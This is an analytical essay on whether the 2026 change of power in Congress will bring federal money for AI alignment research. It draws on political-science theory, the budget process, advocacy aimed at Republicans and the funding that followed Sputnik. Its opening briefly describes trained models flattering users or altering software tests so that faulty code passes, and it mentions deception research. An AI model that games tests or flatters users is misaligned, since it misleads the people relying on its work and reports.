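# Whether a change of political power in Washington helps fund and scale AI alignment research

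## What the question asks and how federal research money is decided

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is needed because developers do not program a modern language model's behaviour directly. They train a very large network on text, then reward it for answers that human raters or other models score highly, and the network develops whatever internal processes earn the reward. These processes usually do what the developers wanted, but sometimes they do something that only looked the same during training, such as telling users what they like to hear or altering a software test so that faulty code passes. The concern grows as systems become more capable, because they can do more damage if their goals differ even slightly from the intended ones.

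Researchers study alignment in several ways. Some work on interpretability, which means tracing the computations inside a network to find out why it gave a certain answer. Others design more dependable training methods, build tests for deception, or look for ways people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Alignment research is narrower than AI safety policy, which includes laws, standards, testing and public spending meant to reduce serious harm from AI. For example, a law that requires companies to report accidents is AI safety policy, but it may not fund any alignment research. Legislators can be eager to pass rules and have no interest in research grants, so an opportunity for one is weak evidence of an opportunity for the other.

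The companies that build the leading models pay for much of today's alignment research, and philanthropists pay for a good part of the rest. The companies have the strongest models, the computers and a commercial reason to want products that follow instructions. The case for public money is that it can fund research they have less reason to fund. A safety method that works for every developer helps a firm's rivals as much as the firm, and a finding that its flagship model deceives users is awkward to publish. Philanthropic money comes from a fairly small number of donors, who can change their minds. Federal grants pay for doctoral students and university laboratories, which normally publish their results openly. But the government pays slowly, university researchers cannot always get access to the models that matter most, and public grants might partly replace money that companies would have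 spent anyway. These are fair objections, and how much they matter depends on a programme's size and who runs it, both of which are political decisions.

The question is whether an election that shifts power in Washington makes federal money for alignment research more likely, larger or longer-lasting. The election of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, was one such shift.

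### What people mean by a realignment

Hopes of this kind often go by the name of "realignment", a word with several uses and an unlucky resemblance to "alignment".

A change of political power sometimes means only that a different party takes the presidency or a chamber of Congress. When a chamber changes hands, new people chair its committees and decide which bills get a hearing. If the other party still holds the White House, government is divided. The House of Representatives changed hands in 2006, 2010, 2018, 2022 and 2026. A swing of a few percentage points can be enough, and it need not reflect anyone's opinion on a subject as small as research grants.

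Political scientists keep the word for something rarer, a lasting change in the voters and issues each party represents. *A Theory of Critical Elections* (Key, 1955) described elections that regroup voters in a way both "sharp and durable". Its main example was New England in 1928, when the Democrats ran Al Smith for president. In Somerville, a largely Catholic city beside Boston where 28 per cent of the people were foreign-born, the Democratic share of the vote had climbed steeply since 1920. In Ashfield, a mostly Protestant farming town of 860, it fell. The gap between the two places was still there in 1952. Key also looked at the 25 New Hampshire towns with the largest Democratic gains in 1932, and found that they fairly soon drifted back to about their old position relative to other towns. The two surges would have looked much alike on election night, but Key could tell them apart because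 he had two decades of later returns.

Walter Dean Burnham, a student of Key's at Harvard, made the idea into a theory of American history. Velasco (2017), in *Walter Dean Burnham*, explains that Burnham saw a constantly changing economy under an old and rigid political structure. Unmet demands on government build up for two or three decades until some event sets off an upheaval, and a new stable order forms. Realignment theorists added that these upheavals bring major changes in government policy. That claim matters most to anyone who wants a new federal programme, but it is one of fifteen that Mayhew (2002), in *Electoral Realignments*, examined and rejected. He argued that American elections, parties and policymaking never followed the schedule the theory predicted. He found the theory "too slippery, too binary, too apocalyptic", and it had no good explanation for why no classic realignment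 came in the late 1960s, when one was due.

According to Velasco, Thomas Ferguson and Jie Chen replied that Mayhew brought neither new data nor statistical analysis, and they offered their own data for a realignment in 1896. Burnham had already loosened the theory in 1991 to cover any abrupt, large change in American politics, with or without a critical election. That accounts for the missing case of the 1960s but makes the theory harder to disprove. Even read generously, the theory helps little with 2026, since the cases are few and decades apart, and nobody can confirm a new one until several more elections have passed.

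In discussions of AI, "realignment" often has another meaning, a single-issue coalition that cuts across the parties, such as religious conservatives and union-minded progressives who both distrust AI companies. This is close to the opposite of what Key and Burnham had in mind. *Critical Realignments and the Public Opinion Poll* (Geer, 1991) points to leading scholars who say realignment requires the parties to polarize on an issue of great concern to the public, whereas a cross-party coalition needs them not to polarize. Such a coalition may well serve a research programme better than a landslide would, because the next election would not remove all its supporters from office. However, its members may agree only on restraining companies.

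### Policy windows and bursts of change

If lasting shifts of the electorate are rare or doubtful, something else must explain why governments leave a subject alone for years and then act on it within months. Most research on this starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a model in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

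Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream holds the matters that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists inside and outside government may refine for years without anyone taking notice. The politics stream holds the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and elections and the personnel changes that follow. A policy window is a short period in which the three streams can join. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress that joining them takes effort. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who spend time, energy and resources on a cause, have to persuade officials that their favoured proposal addresses the current problem.

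Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and the story leads the news for a week, which changes the problem stream. A draft bill that names an agency, a sum and a list of research topics is part of the policy stream. In the politics stream, an election has just given a sympathetic member the chair of the right committee. An advocate who can give that member the draft within the month has a chance, but one who still has to write it probably does not. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) warn that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them, often because attention has moved to a different problem. On this account, an election directly changes only the politics stream.

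Kingdon also studied only how subjects get onto the agenda in the United States. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that he never tried to theorize what happens afterwards, a limit that people who borrow his model tend to miss. Later scholars added another round of joining for the decision itself, in which political leaders use concessions, package deals and manipulation to win a majority. This bargaining may leave a research programme with half the money, or with a topic list broad enough to please everyone.

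Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the same pattern through political attention. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which they and their colleagues set out in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), starts from the fact that Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent subjects at a time. Small communities of specialists, officials and interest groups handle thousands of other subjects in parallel and change each of them a little every year. Occasionally a subject moves beyond these communities. Its public image changes, as that of nuclear power did when opponents replaced the picture of progress with one of danger. Newcomers get involved, attention draws more attention, and policy changes abruptly. The newcomers may also create new institutions, which stay in place after the public has lost interest.

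Baumgartner and colleagues use federal crime policy as their example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together, while many cities had riots. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together, and specialists went back to handling the issue. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the primary cause. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (Epp and Baumgartner, 2014) describes broader evidence from Jones and Baumgartner, who plotted every annual change, after inflation, in some 60 categories of federal spending over 50 years. The changes were heavily clustered near zero, but there were also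 many more very large changes than a bell curve would have. The large changes included cuts as well as increases.

The main criticism of Kingdon's model is that windows are easiest to identify afterwards. When a law passes, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that came together just before. When nothing passes, the historian can say that the window closed unused, or that there was no window. Because the model can explain either outcome afterwards, it doesn't help predict which will happen. Cairney thinks the flexible metaphor that made the model popular is also its weakness, because most scholars apply it superficially. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, who defend the model, concede that the great majority of studies are case studies, and they urge colleagues to avoid "story-telling and confirmation bias". They also argue that the tools for doing better now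 exist. Researchers have written down general hypotheses, chiefly that a change of agenda becomes more likely when a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes for it, and a few have tested parts of the model statistically.

The criticism seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to past cases here, because a list of elections that led to research money proves little unless it also includes the elections that led to none.

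### A $100 million programme, from request to grant

Kingdon's model stops at about the point where the federal budget process starts. Suppose the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research outside medicine, is to start an alignment programme at $100 million a year. NSF officials would draft the plan more than a year before any money was available. In the autumn the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget staff, would accept, reduce or reject it. The president's budget request is due in Congress early the next February. The first yearly spending bill that the Congress elected in November 2026 will write from the start is for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

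The president's budget request is not binding, and Congress can fund things it leaves out, but it shows what the White House will push for. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) reports that the Trump administration requested $4.8 billion less for NSF in fiscal 2027 than Congress had provided for 2026, a cut of 54.7 per cent. The administration requested $854 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's testing centre for advanced AI models, down from $1,847 million.

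The next step is authorization, a law that creates a programme and may set a spending ceiling. The science committees write it. An authorization could allow NSF to spend up to $100 million a year on alignment research for five years, but it would not provide any money. NSF's founding law is broad enough that the agency could probably run the programme without a new authorization, though a statute that names alignment research makes it harder for officials to move the programme to another subject.

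The money comes from the appropriation, a yearly spending law. NSF shares one bill with the Commerce and Justice departments and NASA. That bill came to $82.6 billion for 2026. The subcommittee in charge works within a fixed total, so our $100 million, though little more than 1 per cent of NSF's budget, would have to come from another science programme, the FBI or the census.

*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy, shows how slow this process can be. A House subcommittee approved its version of the 2026 bill in July 2025, and the full House committee approved it in September by 34 votes to 28. The two chambers' negotiated text appeared on 5 January 2026. It passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded.

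Much of the distance between 34–28 and 397–28 comes from the Senate, where it takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. A new majority therefore cannot push our programme through alone, and a minority that likes the programme has some power to protect it. (A special procedure, reconciliation, lets certain budget measures pass with a simple majority, but the yearly appropriations do not go that way.)

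The president can veto the bill that contains the programme, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The president cannot strike out a single line of a spending bill, so $100 million inside a large package is fairly safe and fails only if the whole package does. A separate authorization bill can be vetoed on its own.

If the chambers cannot agree by 1 October, Congress usually passes a stopgap called a "continuing resolution", which funds agencies at a set rate, often last year's, without detailed instructions. This is a nuisance for established programmes but a bigger problem for new ones, which had no funding last year. Stopgaps also ordinarily forbid agencies to start new activities, so our programme would have to wait. It might wait the whole year, as new programmes did in fiscal 2025, when Congress never passed regular spending bills.

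After the president signs the appropriation, the budget office releases the money to NSF in portions. NSF publishes a call for proposals, outside scientists review them, programme officers choose, and universities receive grants that typically run for several years. An unwilling administration can still stop the money at this stage by releasing it late, not publishing the call, or cancelling grants after the award. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to withhold money merely because he dislikes a programme has to ask Congress to cancel the funding, and may hold it for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If he asks near the end of the fiscal year, money that is about to expire can lapse before the 45 days are up. President Trump made such a late request for about $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025.

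### Four measures of success

A proposal to fund research can fail at many points between an election and a grant, so a speech, a bill or even a signed authorization is poor evidence of success. Four measures let us compare past cases, including elections after which nothing happened.

The simplest measure of whether a change of power helps alignment research is the money actually provided. Appropriations count, and grants paid out count for more, but announced sums and authorized ceilings do not count, however large.

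The next criterion is how long the funding lasts, because a doctoral student needs about five years of support and a laboratory needs longer. The strict test is whether a programme continued after the next change of party control, or at least after the departure of the legislator who wrote it.

Staff independence is harder to quantify, and an office can lose it while keeping its whole budget. It can be judged by who chose the research questions, whether scientists could publish results that displeased the administration or a company, and whether anyone lost a post for political reasons.

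The title of a funding call is a poor guide to whether the money paid for the intended research. A call for work on "trustworthy AI" could fund studies of bias in lending software or errors in medical scans, which are worthwhile but do little to show whether a highly capable system is pursuing its developers' goals. Checking requires reading the grant descriptions and adding up how much of the $100 million went to work that an alignment researcher would recognise as relevant to alignment.

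## The case for alignment research made to Republicans after 2024

Advocates of alignment research welcomed the 2024 election as well as the 2026 one. On 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won back the presidency, the technology company AE Studio published a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers of Congress, and AE Studio argued that people might one day look back on this as the best political environment for funding and scaling up alignment research.

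That was an unusual view. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, observed shortly after the election in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that many people in AI safety regarded the result as a disaster. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI.

### AE Studio's argument

The post first argued that Republicans would govern during what was almost certainly a critical period for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. When a reader objected that this was too confident, AE Studio answered that it expected important developments under Trump, though not necessarily AGI itself. This weaker claim is easy to accept, but it would have been equally true whichever party won. It gives a reason to try persuading Republicans without showing that they would listen. Their control of Congress also lasted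 only two years.

AE Studio based its claim that Republicans would listen on its own meetings. Over several months, its staff talked with representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. They explained how little anyone knows about how large models work, and described security holes at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of American technology. Then they let their listeners suggest what to do. Some proposed more money for the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the Trump administration later renamed, and others wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The post is evidence of curiosity at most, because it names none of these people and mentions no bill or sum of money.

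The post presented alignment as a matter of security and national strength. It argued that an AI system outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would, so winning the race to AGI would be worth little unless the winner could control the AGI. It cited Herman Kahn, the strategist who made officials think through nuclear war in detail during the Cold War, as a model of conservative realism. The post also said that alignment did not require slowing AI down or restricting open models, and that research would burden industry less than regulation. AE Studio doubted that the new government would accept any safety measure that made American AI noticeably weaker.

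That promise did not reflect the field's opinion. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers surveyed supported pausing or slowing AI development. One critic replied under the post that policymakers ought to hear such hard truths from the start. AE Studio answered in a later essay that nobody could realistically stop AI development, so the useful question was how to guide it. That may be right about the politics, but a senator who funded the research on these terms might be annoyed to learn that many of the grantees favored a pause or slowdown.

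AE Studio used the same survey as evidence that few advocates were talking to the right. Fewer than 2 per cent of the alignment researchers and effective altruists who responded identified as conservative. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them support AI safety.) AE Studio had posted a questionnaire for each group on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and offered to donate $40 for every eligible response. Four of about 125 researchers, or 3 per cent, and two of about 250 effective altruists called themselves conservative.

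The respondents were volunteers from two forums, not a random sample, but the sample would have to be extremely skewed to hide a large conservative minority. The question measured how people describe their own politics, not whom they lobby. Only about 55 per cent of the researchers identified as progressive, so those who aren't conservative are not all on the left.

AE Studio would gain from the funding it recommends. It specialises in "neglected approaches" to alignment, the same kind of work it asked the government to fund in the post. It acknowledged in a footnote that this had at first made it reluctant to lobby for such work. AE Studio now advertises its work with officials in Congress, the White House and defence agencies, and offers its services as a government contractor. In 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funded a pilot in which AE Studio was to pair six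 alignment researchers with its engineers for two weeks each. The company may be right that Republicans are interested, but the main evidence is its own account of its sales meetings.

### Ball's case for a narrow technical task

Ball reached a similar conclusion by comparing the two parties' habits. He criticised what the columnist Ezra Klein calls "everything-bagel" liberalism, the tendency of Democrats to load each programme with all their other goals. A plan to build American chip factories, for instance, also had to fight climate change, reduce racism and create union jobs. Ball's AI example was the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, which advises developers to consult trade associations, environmental groups and many others about trade-offs involving civil liberties, the planet and the economy. He thought a government that worked like this would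 never concentrate on a hard technical problem such as interpretability. In his account, Republicans win support more through broad values than through favours to interest groups, so they could hire good scientists and leave them to work.

Ball called this an opportunity rather than a prediction. He conceded that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or a form of censorship, and that some wanted to close the testing centre.

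His evidence also has little to do with research money. The framework is voluntary guidance for companies, and its sprawl does not prove that Democrats would run a sprawling grant programme. The AI safety grants that the National Science Foundation began under Biden in 2023 are a fairer test. Republicans can overload a programme too. The press articles that AE Studio lists on its website include one in the New York Post about Trump's "war on 'woke AI'", and a research office ordered to remove left-wing bias from chatbots would have a second task, just as one ordered to promote equity would.

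### Does alignment pay for itself?

The promise to spare industry rests on a technical claim about the "alignment tax", which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. According to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, developers can accept the tax, because someone persuades them or because they all agree to, or researchers can find methods that reduce it. AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) went further, arguing that some methods make a system more capable because they make it better aligned.

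The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on human raters' scores. It makes models less toxic and turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, so every leading developer uses it. Anthropic reported in 2022 that this training improved the abilities of its large models, though models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) lost some ability. AE Studio's 2025 essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* adds ten more examples. In one, models that learned to criticise wrong solutions became better at mathematics than models that learned to imitate correct ones, after only about 50,000 training examples.

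The list is weaker than it looks. Several of the methods mainly improve models' mathematics or planning, and a model can be very good at both while pursuing goals its developers never intended. Another method limits how much models forget during training from human feedback, which reduces a positive alignment tax.

Some readers objected that a negative alignment tax is impossible by definition. The tax is the lowest cost of building an aligned system with a given level of capability, minus the lowest cost of building any system at that level. Because every aligned system is also a system, the tax can be zero but never negative. AE Studio replied that it meant methods so useful that even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt them. Both claims could be right, because today's alignment methods may make most models more useful even if the cheapest dangerous system is still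 cheaper to build than the cheapest safe one. Critics added that a very capable system would clearly be able to behave well but might not do so when it has the chance to do something else, and that better test scores are poor evidence that it would.

If AE Studio is right, public money for alignment would also speed up AI, which most of the researchers it surveyed wanted to slow down. AE Studio replies that companies will build more capable models anyway, so it is better if the improvements come from methods that also make models safer. This argument works when a safer method replaces another way of getting the same improvement, but a method used in addition to the others makes AI advance faster. *The case for a negative alignment tax* itself warns of "safetywashing", passing off capability work as safety work, and a grant officer may not be able to tell the difference.

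A budget official might ask why taxpayers should fund research that improves companies' products. AE Studio answers that early public investment brings costs down until the market takes over. Its essay for LessWrong readers uses the example of solar power, which cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than 30 cents. A nearly identical essay for conservatives uses the F-16 fighter and precision-guided weapons instead. This is a reasonable argument for a subsidy, but it applies to methods that do not yet pay for themselves, so it partly gives up the claim that alignment is free.

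### A Manhattan Project, and who would run it

According to the post, lawmakers liked the idea of a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, took the idea to a wider audience in *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He asked Trump for a huge increase in funding for unconventional alignment research that would pursue many directions at once, because most would fail. The article gives no budget and names no agency to run the programme, so in Kingdon's terms it offered a slogan for the politics stream but very little for the policy stream.

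The 2025 essay was more specific, though it also gave no sums for its proposals. It proposed grants, computing credits or preferential contracts for companies that adopt good alignment methods or openly test new ones. It called for large numbers of AI agents to do alignment research, arguing that this would be worthwhile even if only 1 per cent of their output was useful. It also suggested that computing centres using federal land or money should reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research.

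A congressional commission was already calling for a Manhattan Project to beat China to AGI, and Rosenblatt's article ends by endorsing the idea, provided the project prioritises both capabilities and alignment. One reader of the original post worried that legislators who cared about safety might create the programme, only for its director to care more about the race. The original Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent, because its purpose was to build the atomic bomb first.

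A security programme could also narrow the research. An army wants a system that follows orders and works in unfamiliar conditions. Research on those goals covers part of alignment but doesn't address bad orders. Results might become secret, and questions about a company's civilian products might seem irrelevant. When AE Studio invited applications for its DARPA pilot, one forum member objected that the armed forces are the last people who should have better-controlled AI. The pilot's defenders answered that it counted as basic research, like work funded by NSF grants, and that the military would build AI whether or not alignment researchers helped. They also said that a commander cannot use a system that might be hiding its goals. That last point seems right to me for deception research, but whether anyone else can read the results will depend on the terms of the grant.

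### Miller's appeal to stop the technology

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, asked the right for something different. His *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) gives the text of a speech he made in Washington that September. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many administration staff. Russell Vought, the head of the White House budget office, also spoke there.

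Miller said superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than all of humanity, would ruin education, work, marriage, religion and humanity's chances of survival. He argued, for example, that permanent mass unemployment would leave every family dependent on welfare and end husbands' role as breadwinners. He wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence through strict regulation and treaties, and he wanted the public to treat its developers as evil, but he did not ask for research money.

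People argued about the speech on the forums. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, liked the idea of addressing conservatives in their own language but thought Miller had demonised everyone connected with AI, including much of the safety community. Sotala expected this to make sympathetic listeners discount the people who knew most about technical safety. Miller replied that moral stigma was the main power his side had. He thought technical safety work had no prospect of slowing reckless development and that companies often used it to look responsible.

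Other members argued over whether such an alliance was worth having. Some would work with anyone who helped stop AGI, whatever their reasons. Others suspected that many conservatives mainly disliked chatbots with liberal opinions, and that a company could satisfy them by selling a conservative one. They also doubted that this part of the right would ever support technical research.

By 2026, AI safety advocates were no longer neglecting the right. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that Public First Action set out to support four Republican members of Congress, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. It supported them because they had backed guardrails for AI, which does not necessarily mean they would vote for research grants.

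### The danger of belonging to one party

Advocates who court one party may lose the other's support. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a tentative essay whose author disclaims any expertise, uses gun control as a warning. Experts and officials mostly treated gun control as crime prevention until the National Rifle Association turned to defending gun rights in 1977. It then became part of party identity, and states passed more extreme laws in both directions. Protecting the ozone layer mostly did not become a partisan issue, partly because the evidence of damage was clear and industry helped design the solution.

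AE Studio replies that AI safety already had a partisan label, and that talking to Republicans would help remove it. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) gives this some support, since it described the subject as an ideological battleground five months before the election. But Democrats, who will run both chambers of Congress from January 2027, can also read what was written for Republicans. Both versions of AE Studio's 2025 essay are public, including the one that refers to "us conservatives".

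*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) recommends that the movement take only the political positions its goals require and keep quiet about other issues, such as immigration and the Middle East. Research funding suits this advice better than regulation does, because a modest sum in a large spending bill can pass without most voters hearing of it. But few people will notice if a later Congress removes it.

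### Predictions to test

AE Studio and Ball hedged enough that almost any outcome would fit what they wrote, so their argument needs more specific predictions. If Republican control was good for alignment research, federal grants for it should have risen in 2025 and 2026 above their level under Biden. The money should have come mostly from defence and security agencies, given how AE Studio made its case and how deeply the administration wanted to cut NSF. Calls for proposals should also have been narrower and more technical than under Biden.

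Research money should have grown even while Republicans resisted new rules for AI companies. If Miller is a better guide to conservative opinion, the right's worry about AI should instead have led to bills restricting companies, with little or no money for research.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when power changes hands. If national security appeals to both parties, a programme that began under Trump is likely to keep its budget and staff under a Democratic Congress, and later under a Democratic president. If the partisan label matters more, the new majority is likely to cut the programme or redirect it, even if its research is going well.

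## Sputnik and the research budgets of 1958

The best-known American case of a security scare that led to research money is the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the US government had founded two research agencies and agreed to lend money to students, and Congress had more than doubled NSF's budget. The political setting was also close to the one the 2026 election produced, because the president, Dwight Eisenhower, was a Republican and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress.

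Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit a radio signal. Americans were more worried about the rocket that launched it. The Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably carry a hydrogen bomb to Chicago. On 3 November they launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog.

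Eisenhower tried to calm the public. At a press conference on 9 October he said that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it was no additional threat. According to NASA's monograph on its own origins, his administration even saw an advantage in the launch, because it was planning reconnaissance satellites and Sputnik had just crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest. But his reassurance led many people to conclude that he was out of touch.

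### Johnson's hearings

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, heard the news while entertaining friends at his Texas ranch. An aide later recalled that Johnson began planning an investigation that night. He chaired a subcommittee on military preparedness and saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his party and his career.

The hearings opened on 25 November. Time's *National Affairs* reported that the first witness, the physicist Edward Teller, testified for four hours and gave a gloomy estimate of American strength. NASA's *60 years ago* counts 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. In January Johnson told a closed session that the White House had not yet proposed any increase in air and missile power, so Congress might have to start one itself. The subcommittee then adopted 17 recommendations, which *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*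 (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) summarises as a call for more spending on missiles and space. The vote was unanimous, so the Republican members also supported urging a president of their own party to spend more.

The alarm was partly justified. Van Nimmen and colleagues put the American lag in rocket propulsion at four years or more. But the missile programme was in better condition than the public believed. George Mahon, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on defence spending, opened his hearings by complaining that the administration had not acted boldly enough. A day later, according to Time's *Retreat from Pessimism*, he left a closed briefing and said he was "frankly encouraged". Voters had not heard the briefing, and the pressure on Congress continued.

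### ARPA

The first new institution was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA. Neil McElroy, a businessman with no experience of government, became defence secretary five days after Sputnik's launch. The Army, Navy and Air Force each claimed a role in space. McElroy decided to put satellites and missile defence research under a new agency that would report directly to him.

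Much of the thinking about research funding predated Sputnik, according to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s. In 1954 a House subcommittee recommended that the defence secretary pay for basic research directly, outside the three services. In 1956 James Killian, the president of MIT, told senators that radical ideas for weapons would come from universities and that the government should give universities more money for basic research. Neither appeal had much effect at the time. A month after Sputnik, Eisenhower made Killian his science adviser and soon adopted nearly all of the scientists' programme.

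Eisenhower disliked large defence budgets, but he supported ARPA partly because he was furious with the services for building near-duplicate missiles and then lobbying Congress to pay for them. The services fought the new agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally refused to agree to it, and an Air Force general told Johnson's subcommittee that it would be a very great mistake.

The Democratic Congress was a smaller but real obstacle. On 7 January 1958, Eisenhower asked for $10 million to start ARPA. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought McElroy was using the appropriation to bypass the committee's right to authorize new activities. They settled the dispute with a section in an Air Force construction bill that gave the secretary the necessary powers without naming ARPA. ARPA's future head of administration took the job only after the Pentagon's comptroller promised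 him another if the agency collapsed. McElroy founded ARPA on 7 February, four months after Sputnik.

ARPA's budget for fiscal 1959 was about $500 million, the highest in the period the history covers. Much of this paid for space projects, some of which the military services had already been funding. Within two years, most of these projects had gone to NASA or back to the services. ARPA then had a little over $200 million a year, and its budget was still about that size in the mid-1970s, when inflation had made it worth much less.

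### A space agency and an education law

NASA was also built from an existing agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body with about 8,000 employees and a budget of roughly $100 million. According to a NASA monograph, NACA's general counsel, Paul Dembling, played a principal part in drafting the law that turned it into a space agency. According to *July 29, 1958*, an article in Astronomy (2026), Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a civilian agency in February, he sent Congress a bill in April, and he signed the final version on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October with NACA's laboratories and staff, and NACA's director became its deputy head. A wholly new agency could hardly have started work less than a year after Sputnik. NASA later took over the Army's team of rocket engineers under Wernher von Braun.

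Supporters of federal aid to education had been waiting longer. Education bills had passed the Senate in three Congresses and died in the House, according to the Senate's own account, cited in *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* (Srigyan, 2021). On the day Sputnik was launched, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, sent his chairman, Lister Hill, a memo suggesting that the bill be presented as a defence measure. Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Alabama Democrats, renamed it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Elliott had wanted federal scholarships since he entered Congress. WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* reports that he was already holding hearings on education when Sputnik went up.

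Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1958. It authorized about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. According to NSF's annual report for 1959, the government distributed $30.5 million in loan funds to 1,201 colleges and awarded 1,000 fellowships in the act's first year. Only 46 per cent of the fellows were in biology, physical science or mathematics. Legislators had voted for the act as an answer to Soviet science, but it was fairly close to the general education aid that Hill and Elliott had wanted.

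The defence label brought restrictions. Students who took the money had to sign an oath disclaiming any belief in overthrowing the government, and several leading universities refused to participate, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Defense Education Act Includes Loyalty Oath*. The federal government matched schools' spending dollar for dollar on scientific equipment but not on library books. A complaint in the Congressional Record for 1961 describes a school with a growing stock of equipment and a beautiful library with no reference books.

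### The money before and after the 1958 election

NSF's budget is the closest match to a programme of alignment grants among the budgets that grew after Sputnik. Mazuzan's official history, *The National Science Foundation*, says the agency's appropriation rose from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in fiscal 1959. The agency's own accounts show a somewhat smaller increase. Its *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1958* gives $49.75 million, part of which may already reflect Sputnik because the fiscal year ran until June 1958. Its *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1959* gives $136 million, about 2.7 times as much.

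NSF's new money went to education as well as research. Grants for basic research rose from $19.4 million to $46 million, while spending on fellowships, courses for teachers and better science lessons more than tripled to $64 million, almost half of what NSF spent in 1959. Congress had been pressing a reluctant NSF to train schoolteachers for several years.

The table shows the wider trend, in millions of dollars. The NSF column comes from NSF's record of its funding since 1951. The NASA column comes from Van Nimmen and colleagues and from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*.

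| Fiscal year | NSF funding | NASA appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 16 | – |
| 1957 | 39 | – |
| 1958 | 50 | about 100 (NACA) |
| 1959 | 133 | 331 |
| 1960 | 159 | 524 |
| 1961 | 175 | 964 |
| 1965 | 416 | 5,250 |

NSF's funding had already more than doubled in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik. In June 1957 the agency also recommended federal help for run-down university laboratories. Mazuzan thinks Sputnik mostly sped the government along a course that NSF had already proposed. This seems right for NSF, though the earlier doubling from $16 million is easier to explain without a crisis than the later increase from $50 million to $133 million.

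NASA's early figures overstate the new money because the agency inherited NACA's budget and took over military projects. The *Aeronautics and Space Report* avoids this problem by adding up space spending across the government. The total was $785 million in 1959, and the Pentagon still had $490 million of it. By 1961 the total was $1.8 billion.

In November 1958 the Democrats gained 49 seats in the House and more than a dozen in the Senate. There had been a recession that year, so Sputnik was far from voters' only concern. The landslide cannot have caused the creation of ARPA, NASA or the education act, because all three already existed by then.

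The first budget the enlarged majority wrote from the start was for fiscal 1960. NSF's appropriation rose by 14 per cent to $154.8 million, according to NSF's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1960*, after rising by 173 per cent the year before. Government-wide space spending rose by 36 per cent. The new Congress let the programmes grow, but it did not produce another jump like the one in fiscal 1959.

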